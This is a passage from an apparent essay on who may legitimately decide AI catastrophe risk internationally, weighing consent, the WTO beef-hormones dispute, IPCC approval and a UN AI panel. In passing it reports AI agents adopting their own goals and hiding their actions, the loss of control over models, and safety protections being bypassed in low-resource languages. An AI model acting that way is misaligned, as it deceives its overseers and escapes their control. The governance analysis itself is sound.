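The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts set up by the United Nations. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess these models.

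An American all-clear imposes more on foreigners than an American licence does. The Brazilian founder can avoid the licence by giving up her American customers, which would be expensive, but her neighbour has no way to escape a catastrophe that starts in California.

### Whether a country may refuse

The traditional view in international law is that a rule binds a country only if that country has agreed to it. *Against Consent* cites authorities who treat this as the foundation of international law. It is the international version of what Estlund calls the "libertarian clause" of consent theory, that there is no authority without consent. According to Besson and Marti, states have kept international organisations from becoming more effective and more democratic by insisting on equal consent, and have never created one to coordinate the world's response to climate change.

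Normative consent, the idea that a wrongful refusal does not free anyone from authority, might avoid this problem. Suppose an international AI panel had all ten features on the earlier list, and one country refused to recognise it in order to attract developers who wanted to avoid the panel's verdicts. That country would benefit from the safety provided by other countries' restraint while undermining that safety. If the world needs a common answer about AI risk, the refusal looks wrong in much the same way that Estlund thinks refusing to respect the courts would be wrong.

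A country with no seat on the panel has a better excuse for rejecting its findings, though how good an excuse depends on what the panel decides. People can trust an earthquake study without having a compatriot on the team. On questions of evidence, a country's absence matters mainly when its experts know something the others don't, which can happen with AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that people can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A panel that tested models only in English might miss that danger.

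A seat on the panel matters much more when the panel or its sponsors choose the action threshold. In the earlier example, a rule that cost 1 unit and removed a fifth of the risk of a 1,000-unit catastrophe was worthwhile if the risk exceeded 0.5%. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so 40 units of that loss would fall on them. If they bore the whole cost of the rule and Congress counted only American losses, the threshold would rise to 1 ÷ (0.2 × 40), or 12.5%. Congress would reject the rule even if it accepted the worried founder's estimate of 10%. Brazil could accept every factual finding and still have good reason to reject this threshold, because it ignores Brazilian losses.

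A country probably does wrong by refusing a sound procedure only if the procedure also takes that country's losses into account. Giving the country a seat is the most obvious way to ensure this, although a right to appeal or a vote on the threshold might work as well. A country that turned down a seat would have less to complain about than one that was never offered one.

Müller, in *International Institutions*, goes further. She argues that consent is ultimately irrelevant for institutions with morally mandatory functions, such as keeping the peace or relieving humanitarian disasters. As long as they actually perform those functions, they may coerce states that never agreed to them. This would permit the use of force, which normative consent cannot do. But a sceptical government would deny that an AI panel was protecting anyone, and so deny that it met Müller's condition, which would return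 the argument to the risk itself.

A country's duties also do not automatically bind its people. Even if Brazil's government were wrong to reject the panel, the Brazilian founder would not necessarily have a duty to obey it. The simplest way to create that duty is for Brazil's legislature to write the panel's findings into law, while keeping the power to stop doing so. Her duty would then come from lawmakers she can vote out.

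### Beef hormones and the right to restrict trade

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has dealt for decades with countries that disagree about a risk. Its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures (the SPS Agreement) covers dangers such as contaminated food and plant diseases. A country may restrict imports to protect health, but it must base the restriction on a risk assessment. *Science in the Process of Risk Regulation under the WTO Agreement* (2006) describes the resulting disagreement over whose science counts and whether a government may rely on a minority of scientists.

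The leading case is the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). The European Communities, now the European Union (EU), had banned meat from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada complained, a WTO tribunal ruled against the ban, and the EU appealed.

The appeal judges held that a country has a right to choose a higher level of protection than international standards provide. Because this is a right rather than an exception to a rule, the countries complaining about the ban had to make the first case against it. The risk did not have to reach any minimum size, but it had to be more than the theoretical doubt that science can never remove.

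They also rejected the tribunal's view that a risk assessment must reach a single conclusion matching mainstream opinion. A responsible government may act in good faith on a "divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially if the risk is life-threatening.

The EU still lost, because the judges required a "rational relationship" between the ban and the risk assessment, and most of the EU's studies dealt with the hormones in general, not with residues in meat from treated cattle. One scientist who advised the tribunal did address the meat, saying that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer and that perhaps one of those cases would come from eating meat from treated cattle. The judges decided this was not enough, because he had not studied the residues himself and the other evidence pointed the opposite way.

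The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO let the United States impose trade sanctions worth about $117 million a year, and Canada a smaller amount. The EU commissioned new studies, passed a new version of the ban in 2003 and argued that the sanctions should end. A second tribunal disagreed, but the WTO Appellate Body reversed its main findings in *United States* (2008), partly because the tribunal had taken advice from two scientists who had helped write the international assessments that the EU was challenging. According to the WTO (2008), the EU took the ruling to mean that tribunals should not decide which science is best, only whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the assessment.

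The judges never decided whether the new ban was lawful. In a 2009 settlement, the EU agreed to import more untreated American beef and the United States scaled back its sanctions.

The SPS Agreement does not cover AI catastrophes, but a similar treaty could. Under such a treaty, a country that shared Christiano's or Hubinger's view could keep out a foreign model without waiting for LeCun to agree, and it could set its own threshold at 0.1%. It would need evidence about that model or similar ones, because a general argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous would have the same weakness as the EU's general studies of hormones.

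This reverses the role of dissent in Estlund's theory, where a qualified person who thinks the risk is low can block a justification for restricting her. Under the beef ruling, a respected minority's view that the risk is high can support a restriction on somebody else. The Brazilian founder could fairly ask why a view too controversial to bind Europeans can justify shutting her out of their market. The best answer is that she can still build and sell her model elsewhere.

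That freedom also means the arrangement would do little to reduce the worst risks. A European who avoids treated beef avoids any harm it causes, regardless of what Americans eat. But if 19 of 20 countries banned a dangerous AI system and the twentieth built it, all 20 would face most of the danger.

### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a common account of the evidence without restricting anyone, and it involves governments at nearly every stage. They help choose the topics and, along with observer organisations, nominate the authors. The leaders of each working group, whom governments elect, select the authors. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the final one, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) explains.

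Delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They accept the longer underlying report as a whole, which according to the IPCC (2024) means only that it gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. Authors may afterwards change the underlying report to make it consistent with the summary, so delegates' edits to the summary can lead to changes in the scientific report.

Critics say that approval weakens the message. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that delegates from 195 countries spent a week arguing over the 2023 summary, and that big emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, watered it down.

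A more systematic study, described in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, found less damage. Researchers compared drafts of eight summaries from 2007 and 2014. In a few glaring cases governments deleted large chunks of politically sensitive material, but most summaries became longer and clearer, with more examples. In the one summary the researchers followed throughout, the authors had made most of the changes before the final meeting began. This is good evidence that approval does not usually ruin a summary. But counting words and examples is a poor way to detect lost content, since one deleted paragraph on who caused the emissions might matter more than 20 clearer ones.

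The benefit of government approval is harder to measure, because nobody can compare the IPCC with a version in which governments had no say. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, call governments' endorsement a key element of the IPCC's perceived success, because approval makes states active participants in the assessment. A minister may plausibly find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that her own delegates approved.

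An AI panel that copied the IPCC would be slow, since an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and it would need governments to approve its verdict as well as its procedure. If each of 195 governments independently had a 1% chance of rejecting a sentence, all of them would accept it just 14% of the time. In practice, they keep changing the wording until everyone accepts it. That works for "human activities have warmed the climate", which few governments now deny. A finding that the risk of an AI catastrophe exceeds 1% would probably either be rejected or become too vague to trigger any rule. Estlund wanted a procedure that people could accept even when they rejected its result, but line-by-line approval lets governments block results they reject before they are published.

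### The UN's panel on AI

The UN's AI panel has no such approval stage. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires it to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one report a year, with shorter briefs when needed. The reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They also may not cover military AI, which is a serious limit for anybody worried about catastrophe.

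The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

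The UN General Assembly adopted these terms without a vote in August 2025, but when the Secretary-General proposed the 40 names in February 2026, the United States demanded a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' summary of the speeches, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had links to a state-owned bank.

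According to the Inquirer, the American delegation also complained that the selection had not been transparent and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. In a June speech, an American official again rejected a global framework and urged free-market countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty" instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported in September that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

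The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. In it, the panel says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI are lacking and that evidence on whether governance measures work is limited. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members don't have to endorse every point. Readers can't tell who disagreed with what, although the panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement.

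The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief in September on the attack on Hugging Face, and its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives the main findings. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is close to LeCun's view of the attack. The graver concern was that current training can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, which is closer to Sanders's view. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about one as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Both founders could accept most of this but could not work out from it whether the risk exceeds 1%.

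Another brief, on how countries can build up their own AI capacity, followed in November. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will present its next annual report in May 2027.

### Informing, permitting and binding

These bodies ask very different things of a country that thinks they are wrong.

| Procedure | Effect of its result | Whose agreement the result needs | What a country that disagrees can do |
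|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC summary | Informs governments | Every government taking part, line by line | Hold out for different wording |
| UN panel on AI | Informs governments | Most of the panel's members | Ignore it |
| SPS Agreement | Permits a country to restrict imports | No other country's, unless one complains to the WTO | Complain, and impose sanctions if it wins |
| A binding AI panel, which does not exist | Obliges every country to apply the verdict | Nobody's beyond the panel, but every qualified point of view must be able to accept the procedure | Appeal, and comply in the meantime |

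A body that only informs governments needs to be useful, and a government that ignores it breaks no duty. A rule that permits restrictions needs more justification, because someone loses a market, but respectable evidence is a reasonable condition for that permission. Justifying a body that binds countries requires all of Estlund's argument and an account of who may enforce the body's verdicts.

Success at one level does not necessarily carry over to the next. The UN panel's July report may deserve every government's attention, but the panel did not write it to decide whether anyone should stop training a model. If the General Assembly later made such reports binding, the American complaint about overreach would be much stronger.

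WTO rulings bind the countries that lose, but the beef case shows how limited this can be even among countries that agreed to be bound. The EU kept its ban and put up with sanctions. A country that expected enormous profits from advanced AI might do the same, and sanctions would not protect people elsewhere if its models escaped control. The system also depends on its most powerful members. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

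### Who would supply the experts

Even a country with a seat might suspect that the real decisions are made elsewhere, because rich countries and their companies would supply most of the experts on any international AI panel and nearly all of the evidence. Kenya's government, for example, could vote on the panel's members and still depend on test results from companies in San Francisco.

Something like this has happened in Europe, where the EU AI Act leaves many technical details to standards bodies. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance* finds that more than half the members of the joint committee responsible represent corporate interests, including Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei, and that taking part is often too expensive for anyone else. On Estlund's standard, as with Mill's extra votes, an unproven suspicion that such members favour their employers would be enough to reject a panel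 dominated by companies.

The natural reply is to divide the appointments and funding among countries. The UN panel already does some of this by allowing at most two members per country, so Americans hold 5% of the seats although their country has 75% of the computing power. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. Its author, Tony Oweke, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. He recalls that they wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and guiding the panel, while rich countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

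Both sides had a point. A scientist nominated by a government may feel obliged to it, but a panel with no link to governments will tend to draw on people who are already prominent, most of whom work in rich countries. The American objection makes a compromise even harder. Giving every country a voice in appointments may reassure Brazil, but it alarms the United States because some of those countries are authoritarian. A lottery among candidates who had passed an open test of expertise might satisfy both better than a vote would, if they could agree on the test.

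The UN panel relies on voluntary contributions, and its listed donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. There is no sign that any of them has influenced the findings, but a donor that disliked a report could stop paying. Fixed contributions from every member country, or a levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would remove that threat.

Even with fair appointments and stable funding, the panel would still be summarising other people's research, much of which industry pays for. To check a company's claims, it would need its own evaluators, enough computing power to run tests and a right to examine models before their release. Only the governments of the countries where the companies are based could readily enforce that right. For most of the leading models, that means the United States, which voted against the panel, or China.
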